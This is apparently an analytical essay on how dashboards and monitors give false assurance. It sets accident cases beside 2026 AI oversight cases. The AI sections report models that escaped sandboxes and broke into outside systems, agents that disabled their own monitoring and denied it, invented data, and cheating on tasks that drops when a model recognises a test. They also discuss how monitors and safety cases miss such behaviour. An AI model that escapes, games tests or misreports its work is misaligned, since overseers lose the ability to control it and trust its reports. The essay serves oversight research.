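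The staff had other evidence about the gauge, much of it months old. It had stuck intermittently since a service in August, and managers and contractors had responded with temporary fixes. The gauging system also had a function that might have caught the fault that night. According to a paper on the website of the European Union's Joint Research Centre, an operator could enter the movement they expected in a tank, and the system could raise an alarm if the level didn't match. A flat reading in a tank that was supposed to be filling is that kind of mismatch. But the data suggest that nobody had set the function up correctly for Tank 912 that night, and operators had not been using it as intended.

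The investigators mostly recommended changes to equipment and management. The Competent Authority stressed that companies should understand their safety-critical equipment, respond quickly to signs that it is failing, and give staff enough time for safety. *Buncefield report targets level gauging systems* (*Process Engineering*, 2007) reported that a separate investigation board saw potential safety benefits in newer fuel-level sensing technology. A better sensor would have made a stuck reading less likely, but staff would also have needed a way to tell a stuck reading from a steady one.

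Workload made this harder. The depot was handling more fuel than before, and control room staff had little control over the flow rate or timing of deliveries through two of the three pipelines. They did not have enough information at hand to manage the incoming fuel precisely, and head office gave them too little engineering support. Relying on alarms is a natural way to cope with that much work, but it is also the most harmful habit when the alarms can't fire.

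### GitLab: backups that failed without a message

GitLab runs a website where programmers store and work on code. It kept its users' comments, accounts and project details in a main database, with a standby copy. A job was supposed to make a separate backup every 24 hours and upload it to storage. The system was set to send an email if the job failed.

GitLab's engineers had no backups and received no emails about the failures. The company's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) traces the missing backups to a mismatch between two versions of the database software. The backup job ran on a server that held no database files, so a script that looked there for the version number found nothing and defaulted to version 9.2. The database was on 9.6, and the backup tool stopped with an error. The system sent failure notices, but the mail server rejected them because they lacked a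 form of authentication, so the engineers received no email whether a backup failed or succeeded.

GitLab's staff had enabled disk snapshots for some other servers but not for the database servers, because they assumed that their existing backup procedures were sufficient. They could easily have checked, since anyone who opened the backup storage folder would have seen that it was empty, and a trial restore would have failed at once. Nobody tested restores because nobody was responsible for it.

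GitLab discovered the failure on 31 January 2017, after an engineer deleted the wrong data. The standby database had fallen behind the main one, and engineers were trying to rebuild it with a copying tool that appeared to hang. The tool waits silently until the main database starts sending data, but neither GitLab's instructions nor the tool's official documentation explained this clearly. One engineer suspected that leftover files were the problem and tried to clear the standby's data directory, but ran the command on the main database instead. The command deleted about 300 GB within a second or two.

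GitLab's staff mistakenly assumed that the backups worked because they received no failure emails. On the same system, one of them mistakenly assumed that something was wrong because the copying tool produced no output. Neither absence was enough to show whether things were working, and people interpreted each according to what they expected.

By luck, an engineer had taken a snapshot of the database for an unrelated test about six hours before the deletion. The company restored the site from that snapshot after roughly 18 hours of copying. The company lost about six hours of changes, affecting around 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts. Without the snapshot, it would have lost almost a full day of changes.

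GitLab planned to monitor its backups, test automatically whether it could restore them, and appoint an owner for the safety of its data. It also started a public dashboard of its backups. When it published the post-mortem, the dashboard showed that the latest regular backup was three days old, and the company explained that it had paused the job while it rebuilt its standby servers. Readers could see from the dashboard that backups had stopped, which the engineers had been unable to tell from an inbox with no failure emails.

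### Air France 447: a warning that stopped during a stall

In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of an Air France plane over the Atlantic. The crew lost reliable speed readings, and the plane stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. A stall warning sounded, but it stopped while the plane was still stalled, because the plane's systems treated measurements of that angle as invalid when the measured speed fell below 60 knots.

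The warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds before it stopped, and according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the pilots never referred to it. The Flight Safety Foundation, summarising the French investigation, wrote that the crew either believed the warnings were spurious or mistook the shaking of the plane for a sign of excessive speed. Either explanation could account for their failure to respond while the warning was sounding. The investigators' findings don't establish that the pilots thought they had recovered when the warning stopped.

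The design is a hazard even if it didn't mislead this crew. A pilot who correctly responds to a stall by lowering the nose can speed the plane up enough for the measurements to become valid again, which would restart the warning. The investigators recommended a review of how the stall warning works at very low speeds, as the magazine Flying reported, along with better training and changes to how cockpit instruments indicate problems.

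### False displays, silent displays and other causes

The table separates displays that showed something false from those that gave no signal. The last column lists other causes that mattered about as much as the interface, or more.

| Display | What was wrong with it | Other important causes |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, valve light | True of the command, false of the valve | Training on emergency water; no warning to plants after earlier incidents |
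| FirstEnergy, alarms | Silent | IT staff did not tell operators; overgrown trees |
| FirstEnergy, paper charts | False: old readings drawn as new | Nobody noticed the flat lines |
| Buncefield, fuel level | False: an old level shown as current | Months of temporary fixes; heavy workload |
| Buncefield, level alarms and switch | Silent | Alarms shared one reading; missing padlock |
| GitLab, failure emails | Silent | No owner for restore tests |
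| Air France 447, stall warning | Silent once its input became invalid | Training; crew did not respond while it sounded |

At Buncefield, nobody noticed for two and a half hours that the level reading stayed flat during a delivery, which is impossible if the gauge works. At FirstEnergy, nobody seems to have noticed the flat lines on the charts. A false reading should be easier to notice than a missing alarm, because it can contradict other information the operators have, but the staff at both places depended on alarms to tell them when to look. Buncefield's alarms were calculated from the false reading, so they did not sound. A safety dashboard has the same weakness if its alerts and its displayed score come from the same broken grader.

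The failures also involved different kinds of absent evidence. FirstEnergy's alarm checks and GitLab's backups are missing results, because the work never finished. Buncefield's level alarms were vacuous once the gauge had stuck, because they could not go off however much petrol was in the tank. The light at Three Mile Island is closest to an uncertified result, because it reliably showed that the command had been sent, but nobody had established that it also showed the valve's position.

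The interface seems to have mattered most in the FirstEnergy case. The operators had accurate data in the system and, for a while, time to use it, but they lacked a sign that the alarms had stopped working. A phone call from the IT staff could also have alerted them. At Three Mile Island, either a better light or better training could probably have prevented the damage. The interface explains less at Buncefield, where people had been dealing with the unreliable gauge since August and would have learned nothing new from a banner reading "gauge may be stuck".

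Before three of the accidents, people other than the operators had the crucial information. FirstEnergy's IT staff knew that the servers had failed. Buncefield's managers and contractors knew about the gauge. The manufacturer of the Three Mile Island reactor knew that relief valves had stuck open nine times at its customers' plants, but had not told the customers. The same could happen with an AI safety dashboard if an engineer gets a page about a broken sandbox but a release reviewer sees only a tick. At GitLab, by contrast, the notices reached nobody.

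These cases can't show how often missing readings mislead operators. Investigators write long reports about disasters, such as these or the 2009 Washington Metro collision, but rarely about a frozen alarm system that somebody noticed within a minute. Hindsight is also a problem, because the one important clue among a hundred alarms is much easier to pick out when the outcome is known.

The reports do mention some less dramatic failures. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed before 2003, and Buncefield's gauge had stuck several times before the night of the fire. From incomplete data, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission knew of five relief valve failures to close properly in about 230 openings at reactors of Three Mile Island's general type, and only the one at Three Mile Island had significant consequences. If all those valves had had a light like Three Mile Island's, "closed" would have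 been right about 98% of the time. The President's Commission found nine earlier failures, all at plants from one manufacturer, which suggests that the true figure was lower. Even so, an operator could have gone years without seeing the light be wrong.

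## Where does AI oversight produce unearned passes?

Accident investigators can often reconstruct what an operator saw minute by minute. Reports from AI companies and their evaluators describe what a model did and which controls failed, but seldom what the person in charge saw on screen. Most of the cases from 2025 and 2026 therefore show that the conditions for a mistaken pass existed, and only a few show somebody accepting one.

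### Activity that nobody was monitoring

In 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the end of September, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told MIT Technology Review that the company now monitors all its training runs as well as its deployed models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news site's summary of the article. The word "now" suggests that some training runs were previously unmonitored. If so, an empty alert list for those runs was a missing result, like the 88% of traffic in row D that nobody examined.

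Chen attributed the known escapes to one cluster of tests in May and June, which involved a few models and flawed procedures that OpenAI has since dropped. That may be right, but the company was still reviewing logs of agent activity going back to January, so it could not yet know whether it had found every case.

OpenAI had disclosed six other incidents two weeks earlier, the oldest from the previous October. The company said it had lacked sufficient controls to catch the behaviour and that its models had advanced faster than it expected (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Its announced timetable for future disclosures allows six business days for a case that is ready to publish, 12 for one that needs a minor investigation, and longer for complex cases involving other organisations. Even if OpenAI keeps to this timetable, a regulator's analyst who sees no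 new disclosures learns almost nothing about whether incidents occurred in the past two weeks.

Outsiders have sometimes waited much longer to be notified. The Australian government has said that OpenAI took 84 days to tell it about a breach of the national health-care system, according to *Media Monitor*.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed a gap in its own monitoring in its August 2026 risk report. A section of the report covers an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, as the blogger thezvi notes in his commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*.

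By late October, OpenAI was testing its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and auditing its current internal traffic. Tests like these can supply the sensitivity figure missing from row D, but they can't show what happened in a run that nobody recorded.

### A search that missed an incident

After the events at OpenAI, Anthropic searched its own records for cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude might have had internet access, scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. But the search had missed a set of transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff noticed this in August while assembling material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. The missed transcripts contained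 a fourth incident, from January.

All four incidents happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The staff running the tests presumably also believed it had no access, or they would have closed the connection.

Anthropic argues that it would probably notice if its models were seriously misbehaving, partly because it monitors their transcripts. thezvi objects that the company noticed these intrusions only when it looked for them. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's monitoring at the time, but it doesn't show how well later monitoring works.

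Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Coverage was no longer the main weakness, so the value of this result depends on the search's sensitivity. The search was enormous, but this evidence of its sensitivity comes from only four known incidents, all of which it found. By the zero-failure bound, a search with that record could still miss up to 53% of such incidents. Even that bound is optimistic, because the four incidents were alike and Anthropic already knew about them when it ran the search.

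A release test could also easily miss a failure as rare as these incidents. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 1 in 47,000, if each incident was a single transcript. At that rate, a test with row A's 2,000 runs would show no failures about 96% of the time, and a tester would need roughly 141,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. However, the risk was concentrated in evaluations with a faulty network connection, so checking the connection would have taken far less effort than running more tests.

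### A "low" risk rating and the reasons behind it

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions, as low for several reasons. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as planning something complicated without writing any of it down. It thinks severe misalignment across a wide range of situations would probably have shown up in training or testing. It also expects its monitoring and security to stop most of the harm a misaligned model might attempt.

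According to thezvi's summary, these claims together would make the risk "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" to allow for uncertainty. The company also says it could be wrong, for example if its models have stronger covert capabilities or recognise tests more often than it believes.

In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence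 suggested.

The doubt about the methods matters more than the agreement about the rating. If a method would produce a "low" rating whether the risk was low or high, that rating is not evidence about the risk. In that case, METR's agreement rests on its separate judgment of what the models could do. The rating is therefore uncertified for any later model, because each new model is likely to be more capable, which weakens the main reason for the rating.

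Someone who saw only "Misalignment risk: low (externally reviewed)" would see the correct risk level for July's models, as far as METR could tell, but would get no warning about how quickly that rating might become outdated.

"Externally reviewed" can also describe very different amounts of work. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

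METR had far more access, including to extensive private data, for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared two weeks later. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from the use of AI to speed up AI research, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by July. A dashboard with separate rows for the level of risk and the threshold would have needed a tick for the level of risk and a question mark for the threshold.

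### What a failed test of ability can show

Developers hope their models will fail tests for dangerous abilities. In its scheming inability safety case, Google DeepMind uses such failures to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. According to DeepMind, a misaligned model would need both situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans to cause such harm. The tests are meant to show that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

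*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* argues that a score alone does not settle whether a model is unable to scheme. The reviewers ask whether the result is more likely if the claim of inability is true than if it is false, and by how much. A failed test is strong evidence of inability only if a capable model would probably have passed.

Suppose a reviewer starts with a 20% belief that a model has dangerous stealth abilities, and that an incapable model always fails the test for them while a capable one fails only 10% of the time. If the model fails, the reviewer's belief should fall to 2.4%. But if there is an even chance that a capable model would recognise the test and fail on purpose, a capable model would fail 55% of the time, and the same result on the same test should lower the reviewer's belief only to 12%.

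These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to get. Two members of the review team tried to weigh DeepMind's evidence this way. They found the exercise forced them to examine the tests carefully, but the outputs were not directly useful.

A bigger problem for the safety case is that severe harm may not require stealth. The reviewers point to two accidents in which nobody was hiding anything, but ordinary checks failed to stop a single change from reaching an important system. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

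An AI agent with permission to make that kind of change would not need to be especially stealthy if the checks were as weak as they were at those companies. This holds even if, as a defender of the safety case could argue, the incidents there were accidents and deliberate sabotage would have to get past people looking for it. The test result could be correct and still not support the claim on the dashboard.

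The reviewers also question how long the result lasts. If a model stays below DeepMind's alert threshold for a dangerous ability, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular round of testing will also stay below it. This is the assumption behind row F. It is harder to accept here because, as the reviewers note, situational awareness makes a product more useful, so the developer is trying to increase it.

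Some evidence already suggests that this part of the argument would be difficult to repeat. A later Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, wrote in its reasoning during AISI testing that evaluators were reading it, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AISI's testers could therefore observe the model in very few cases where it had not considered this. The finding does not show that the model was sure it was being tested, or that it would have behaved differently otherwise.

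*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a different measure, from Anthropic. An investigator reviews each transcript with tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means the model treated the situation as a test and this affected something it chose to do. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

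The 43% figure is lower than AISI's 96% but in one way more worrying, because it counts cases where awareness influenced a choice. Anthropic is criticised by cheema for giving little or no estimate of how, or how much, the behaviour changed. A release reviewer who sees a good score on the same audit therefore can't correct for the change.

An incident at AISI suggests that awareness of being tested does not always make a model look safer than it is. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack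 would harm real people.

Some researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Such behaviour still shows that the model can misbehave. Good behaviour should not be given the same weight as evidence of alignment when the model suspects a test, because that suspicion may be why it behaved well.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. A dashboard would show a pass in either case, even though the two explanations lead to very different predictions about how the models will behave outside the test.

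A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests how large the effect could be. It used a coding task with a tempting shortcut that would count as cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

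If a model cheats in 7% of runs, a batch of 20 runs has a 23% chance of containing no cheating. At 34%, the chance is about 1 in 4,000. So if a developer's test is as easy to recognise as the added line made this one, the developer could well see a clean batch from a model that would almost never produce one in ordinary use.

peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and tried one change to one task. But another result points the same way. Fable 5.2 had cheated in only about 10% of runs on a benchmark of similar traps, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. On an ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws, it exploited them anyway. The low score seems to be real evidence about traps and much weaker evidence about everything else.

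In the extreme case, a model would recognise every test and behave perfectly in all of them, so the tests would be meaningless because it could never fail. None of these results is that bad. Fable 5.2 still cheated in 7% of runs when told it was in a benchmark, and Mythos 5 failed AISI's evaluation badly while reasoning that it was in a simulation.

The problem may get worse. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that allow people to oversee AI agents and found that many are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A sensitivity figure from last year's models could therefore be too high for this year's, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

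### Status reports written by AI

Agents often report on their own work, and an operator may read the report without opening the files behind it. Suppose an agent is assigned a deception test and the test file is missing. If the agent leaves this out of its report, the operator has no more reason to look further than they had with the tick in row C.

Some real reports have filled the gap with false information. Fried and Sabin describe an incident in which a model could not retrieve the earnings data it was asked for and made up the figures. In another incident they describe, during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models aimed to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data. An invented figure is worse than a blank cell because it looks like every other figure in the table.

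Asking an agent whether it weakened its monitoring is not a reliable check. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that some of its agents weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it.

peralice describes what it is like to be on the receiving end. Automatic graders had marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating. After skimming the runs, peralice suspected that the graders were faulty, because the model's own explanations sounded honest. On closer inspection, the graders were right. The explanations gave numbers that differed from those in the code, in ways that materially changed what the solution did. For a while, a plausible account from the model had outweighed a correct warning.

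### AI reviewers that accept assurances

Some of the operators in AI oversight are now AI systems. AISI notes that it is typical to use one advanced AI agent to monitor another. Like human operators, these monitors read the output of other tools, so they can make similar omission errors.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested this on 916 pairs of functions written in C and C++. One function in each pair had a security flaw, and the other was the same function after programmers had fixed it. Language models judged whether each function was vulnerable, sometimes with notes that supposedly came from a program that analyses code.

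The notes were accurate in some conditions and false in others. Suppose a function reads an item from a list without first checking that the item exists. A false *assurance* would be a note that the function includes this check. A false *alarm* would be a note that the check is missing after it has been added. The model was given the whole function, so it could have verified either note.

The study covered 16,572 audits with eleven model configurations from four companies. Liu and Gao compared each false note with true notes about the same operations.

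| Notes given to the model | Effect |
|---|---|
| All true notes, compared with no notes | Accuracy rose by 2 points, which could be chance |
| False assurances, compared with true notes | Detection of real flaws fell by 11 points for one model and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven others |
| False alarms, compared with true notes | Accuracy never fell significantly, and often rose |

When an alarm reported that a check was missing, the models tended to look for it and find it. They disputed false assurances far less often, perhaps partly because it is easier to find something that exists than to establish that it doesn't. An assurance seems to remove the motive for looking, as the "Cancer Absent" message may have done for Patterson and Kunar's students.

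The size of the effect is uncertain. Some models flag nearly every function as vulnerable, so an alarm can do little to change their verdicts, which makes models hard to compare. Liu and Gao therefore used a measure that accounts for direction and repeated the test on seven new models. False assurances again shifted verdicts more than false alarms did, by 16 percentage points on average, with a plausible range of 10 to 24.

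In a smaller preliminary study, one model judged both functions correctly in 10 of 30 pairs without notes and in 11 with them. When Liu and Gao presented the same facts as a checklist to work through, the number fell to 5 or 6, because the model called more functions safe once it had finished the list. Thirty pairs are too few to prove much, but this test resembles a dashboard more closely than the larger study does, since a release reviewer sees something like a completed checklist.

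Liu and Gao also looked for remedies. On the first set of functions, the best instruction presented assurances as claims that the model should verify. This raised accuracy by 18 points, but it did not work on new data.

Checking the notes in a separate step worked better. Before the main audit, a model compared each note with the code in a separate request, and the auditing model was then told which notes this check had refuted. In a test on 300 new pairs, with the hypothesis fixed in advance, this raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points and did no harm when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been chance, so the evidence is decent for one model but weak for the method in general.

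The study used isolated functions and deliberately false notes. A safety monitor reads long records of an agent's work, where an assurance may be much harder to verify. Still, several oversight systems pass cases through a series of automated reviewers. If an early reviewer attaches a note such as "no concern found", these results are a good reason to check how the next reviewer treats it.

### Which cases show somebody being misled?

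The table separates cases where somebody formed a false belief from those that show only the conditions for one.

| Case | Kind of absent evidence | Was somebody misled? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's unmonitored training runs | Missing | Not shown |
| Anthropic's first search | Missing | Yes: the published count was one too low |
| Evaluations that Anthropic believed were offline | Uncertified | Apparently: nobody closed the connection |
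| Anthropic's wider search | Low-sample, as to its sensitivity | Not shown |
| Anthropic's "low" rating | Uncertified for later models | Not shown: METR thought the rating was right |
| DeepMind's safety case | Uncertified | Not shown: it is unclear whether DeepMind used it to decide on a release |
| Tests that Mythos 5.2 may have recognised | Uncertified, and vacuous in the extreme case | Not shown |
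| Earnings data that a model made up | Missing | Not shown: Fried and Sabin mention nobody who relied on the figures |
| Fable 5.2's false explanations | Uncertified | Yes, briefly: peralice doubted a correct grader |
| False assurances about code | Uncertified | Yes, but the reviewers were AI models in an experiment |

None of the human cases involves a documented green tick. Anthropic's staff relied on a search and a description of the test environment, and peralice relied on a model's explanation. These cases therefore do not establish that safety dashboards mislead the people who run AI systems.

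The shortage of such cases, like row D's "0 alerts", is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. A company that publishes an incident explains what its model did, and has little reason to describe a reviewer who approved something after misreading a screen. There may be nobody else collecting these mistakes.

### What EU law asks for

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act mentions this bias by name and requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to supply it in a way that enables the people overseeing it to remain aware of the bias, especially if the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. Those people must also be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and ignore or override it.

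The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems. EU negotiators agreed in 2026 to postpone this to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The Article probably won't cover most of the dashboards described here. It applies to high-risk systems, and a tool that an AI company uses to review its own models doesn't count as high-risk just because the models are powerful. A monitor for agents that help run an electricity grid might qualify, because the list of high-risk systems includes safety components of critical infrastructure.

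Where the Article applies, it requires awareness of automation bias but does not specify how a screen should display a test that never ran. Awareness may not be enough, because teaching the students in Skitka's study about both kinds of error did not detectably reduce their omission errors.

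## Does showing gaps and uncertainty change what people conclude?

When a check has not run, a screen that shows "Not run" is more accurate than one that shows a green tick, but it improves safety only if operators act differently when they see it. Researchers have tried many ways of displaying missing and uncertain data, mostly on charts of subjects such as tweets, stocks and bus times. These displays often changed what people concluded, but they did not always make people more cautious.

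### A public dashboard of AI risk

The nearest direct evidence comes from Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. They built the Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard run by EuroSafeAI that grades 18 AI models from F to A+ on four kinds of risk. Users can open a row to see the benchmarks behind a grade, and can switch from an average score to a worst-case score, which counts only the model's worst answer across several versions of each question. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B both average about 72 out of 100, but their worst-case scores are 36 and 50.

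The researchers asked 21 people to explore the dashboard freely and then rate 13 statements from 1 to 5. The table paraphrases five of the statements.

| Statement | Rated 4 or 5, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| It is clear whether a higher score is better or worse | 20 |
| I understand what the score represents | 20 |
| I can tell missing measurements from poor performance | 12 |
| The dashboard makes clear that one overall score can't establish that an organisation is "safe" | 12 |
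| I understand what the score does not represent | 10 |

The participants were a convenience sample, people the researchers could easily reach, and they reported only their own understanding. The researchers did not test whether the 12 who felt able to recognise missing measurements could do so, and no comparison group used a different dashboard. Even with a random sample, the Wilson interval for 12 out of 21 would run from 37% to 76%.

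The statement about missing measurements is also only about mistaking a gap for *poor* performance. Someone who made the more dangerous mistake of taking a missing deception test for a good result could truthfully agree with it.

The low score for the last statement is more worrying, because the grades have limits that a user could easily overlook. For example, the grade for loss of control rests on a single benchmark of forced-choice questions about things like whether the model wants power or would side with other AI systems against the people running it. Anthropic's models get a B+ in that row, and a user who doesn't open it to see that there is only one benchmark might think the grade covers far more.

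The dashboard's own grading had gaps too. To check the two AI models that graded answers, Emmerson and colleagues had people score a sample of 95 responses. One grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to score 12 of them, including 10 of the 15 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On the five weapons responses it did score, it agreed perfectly with the human raters (1.00). The other grader scored all 15, and its agreement was 0.84. The paper prints the number of responses beside each figure, and a reader who ignores it could conclude that Sonnet is the better grader.

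### Charts with filled gaps

In *Where's My Data?*, Song and Szafir (2018) tested how people read charts with filled-in gaps. Each chart showed the number of tweets collected in each minute of an hour. The researchers deleted up to 30% of these 60 values at random, then filled each gap with a zero, with the average of the remaining values, or by interpolation, which draws a straight line between the neighbouring points.

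They also varied how the charts drew the filled values. Some designs highlighted them in a bright colour, some faded or sketched them, some added error bars (lines that show a range around a value), and one left them out. Across four studies, 303 people judged which half-hour had the higher average or the larger rate of change. They also rated how complete and reliable the data seemed, which gave a perceived quality score from 1 to 7. The table shows the results for the 80 people who compared averages on bar charts.

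| How the chart drew the filled values | Perceived data quality | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bars with error bars | 4.82 | 81% |
| Coloured bars | 4.71 | 83% |
| Bars that fade out at the end | 4.71 | 80% |
| Sketched bars | 4.41 | 79% |
| Dashed outlines | 4.32 | 75% |
| Points with error bars | 4.26 | 76% |
| Left out | 3.60 | 76% |

People gave lower ratings when more data were missing, so the designs did not completely hide the loss. But they rated data much higher when the gaps were filled with coloured estimates than when they were left empty. That may be reasonable for a chart of tweets, where the gaps were random and a missing minute can be estimated fairly well from the minutes around it. The deception test in row C has no neighbouring results to estimate from in this way, so a bright marker around an estimated result could make operators more confident when a safety screen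 should make them less so.

Error bars could make poor substitutes for missing values look better. When line graphs showed zeros in place of them, people comparing averages gave a quality rating of 4.09 if the line ran through the filled-in points and their error bars, and 3.50 if it didn't. They were no more accurate with the connected line, answering correctly about 69% of the time, compared with about 70% without it. Song and Szafir suspect that connected error bars keep perceived quality high while real quality falls, but they say this needs more testing.

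How missing values were filled in also affected accuracy. On line graphs, people correctly identified the higher average in 81% of trials when gaps were filled by interpolation, 77% with averages and 73% with zeros. Answers were scored against the remaining real data. The difference was smaller but in the same direction when people compared averages on bar charts. When they compared rates of change on bar charts, however, zeros led to more correct answers.

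Dashboards also fill gaps. Leaving unchecked rules out of the total gives the same score as assigning each one the average result of the checked rules. Counting unchecked rules as failures fills the gaps with zeros. In Song and Szafir's studies, people saw charts filled with averages as higher in quality than charts filled with zeros. A dashboard that drops its crashed tests may therefore look more credible than one that counts them as failures, even though dropping them makes the score too high.

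A zero is harder to spot on a bar chart, where a bar of height zero looks the same as no bar. *Visualization of missing data* (Alsufyani, Forshaw and Fernstad, 2024) describes an early study by Eaton and colleagues that compared zeros, blank spaces, and blank spaces with an icon explaining the gap. People sometimes didn't notice that data were missing when a default value replaced them. Even those who noticed could still draw general conclusions from partial data. A monitor that shows "0 alerts" when it is down creates the same problem, made worse because the operator hopes to see zero alerts.

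### Knowing how much is missing

An experiment in *Evaluating the Use of Uncertainty Visualisations for Imputations* (Sarma, Guo and colleagues, 2022) suggests that printing the amount of missing data beside the score is not enough to prevent misreading.

Their 202 participants saw scatterplots (charts that show each item as a dot) of data sets with 50 items in two groups. The researchers removed 30% or 50% of the items' values, more often from one group than from the other. If the group with more gaps also has higher values, leaving out its incomplete items makes the visible average too low. The same distortion occurs when the hardest safety tests are the most likely to crash.

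Each participant used one of six displays. One simply left out the incomplete items, as common charting software does, and the other five filled the gaps with estimates:

- **Average only.** A hollow dot marks the average of 50 estimates for the missing value.
- **Confidence interval.** A line through the hollow dot shows the range that should contain the value 95% of the time.
- **Density plot.** A small curve at each item is widest where the value is most likely to be.
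- **Gradient.** A strip is darkest where the value is most likely and fades towards unlikely values.
- **Animated samples.** The chart changes every 0.4 seconds, and each frame shows one possible set of values for all the missing items.

Participants estimated the average along one axis, then rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The table shows the probability, under the researchers' statistical model, that each display reduced the average error compared with leaving the items out. It also shows the estimated chance that a typical participant would rate their confidence at 3 or more.

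| Display | Probability that it reduced the average error | Chance of confidence of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete items left out | – | 64% |
| Average only | Over 99% | 52% |
| Gradient | Over 99% | 46% |
| Density plot | Over 99% | 38% |
| Animated samples | 95% | 33% |
| Confidence interval | Over 99% | 31% |

People were most confident, and their answers were furthest off on average, when the chart hid the incomplete items. The researchers had told everyone what proportion of the data was missing, and the instructions beside the chart broke this down by group. Participants therefore had the information to suspect a distortion, but the visible dots still biased their answers.

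Confidence intervals came closest to removing the distortion, though individual answers varied more than when the chart left the items out. But when participants had to fit a trend line instead, they made it too steep with every display, and confidence intervals probably worsened this error. Animated samples were the most promising display for trends, with a 91% chance of reducing the average error when half the data were missing. However, a full cycle of 50 frames takes 20 seconds, so a reviewer with 600 rows would need over three hours to watch one cycle for each.

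People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Its correlation with error was only -0.16 for averages and about zero for trends. Sarma and colleagues suggest that lower confidence may sometimes be desirable, because it can stop people from drawing strong but wrong conclusions.

### Choosing stocks with missing figures

Release reviewers have to make a decision, not just estimate an average. *Understanding the Effects of Visualizing Missing Values on Visual Data Exploration* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes a small study in which 18 people built an imaginary portfolio from 81 stocks, some of which lacked figures such as earnings per share. Nine people used a scatterplot that hid any stock lacking either of the plotted figures and showed the number of hidden stocks in the corner. The other nine used a scatterplot that showed each of those stocks with error bars, at a position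 estimated from the three most similar stocks.

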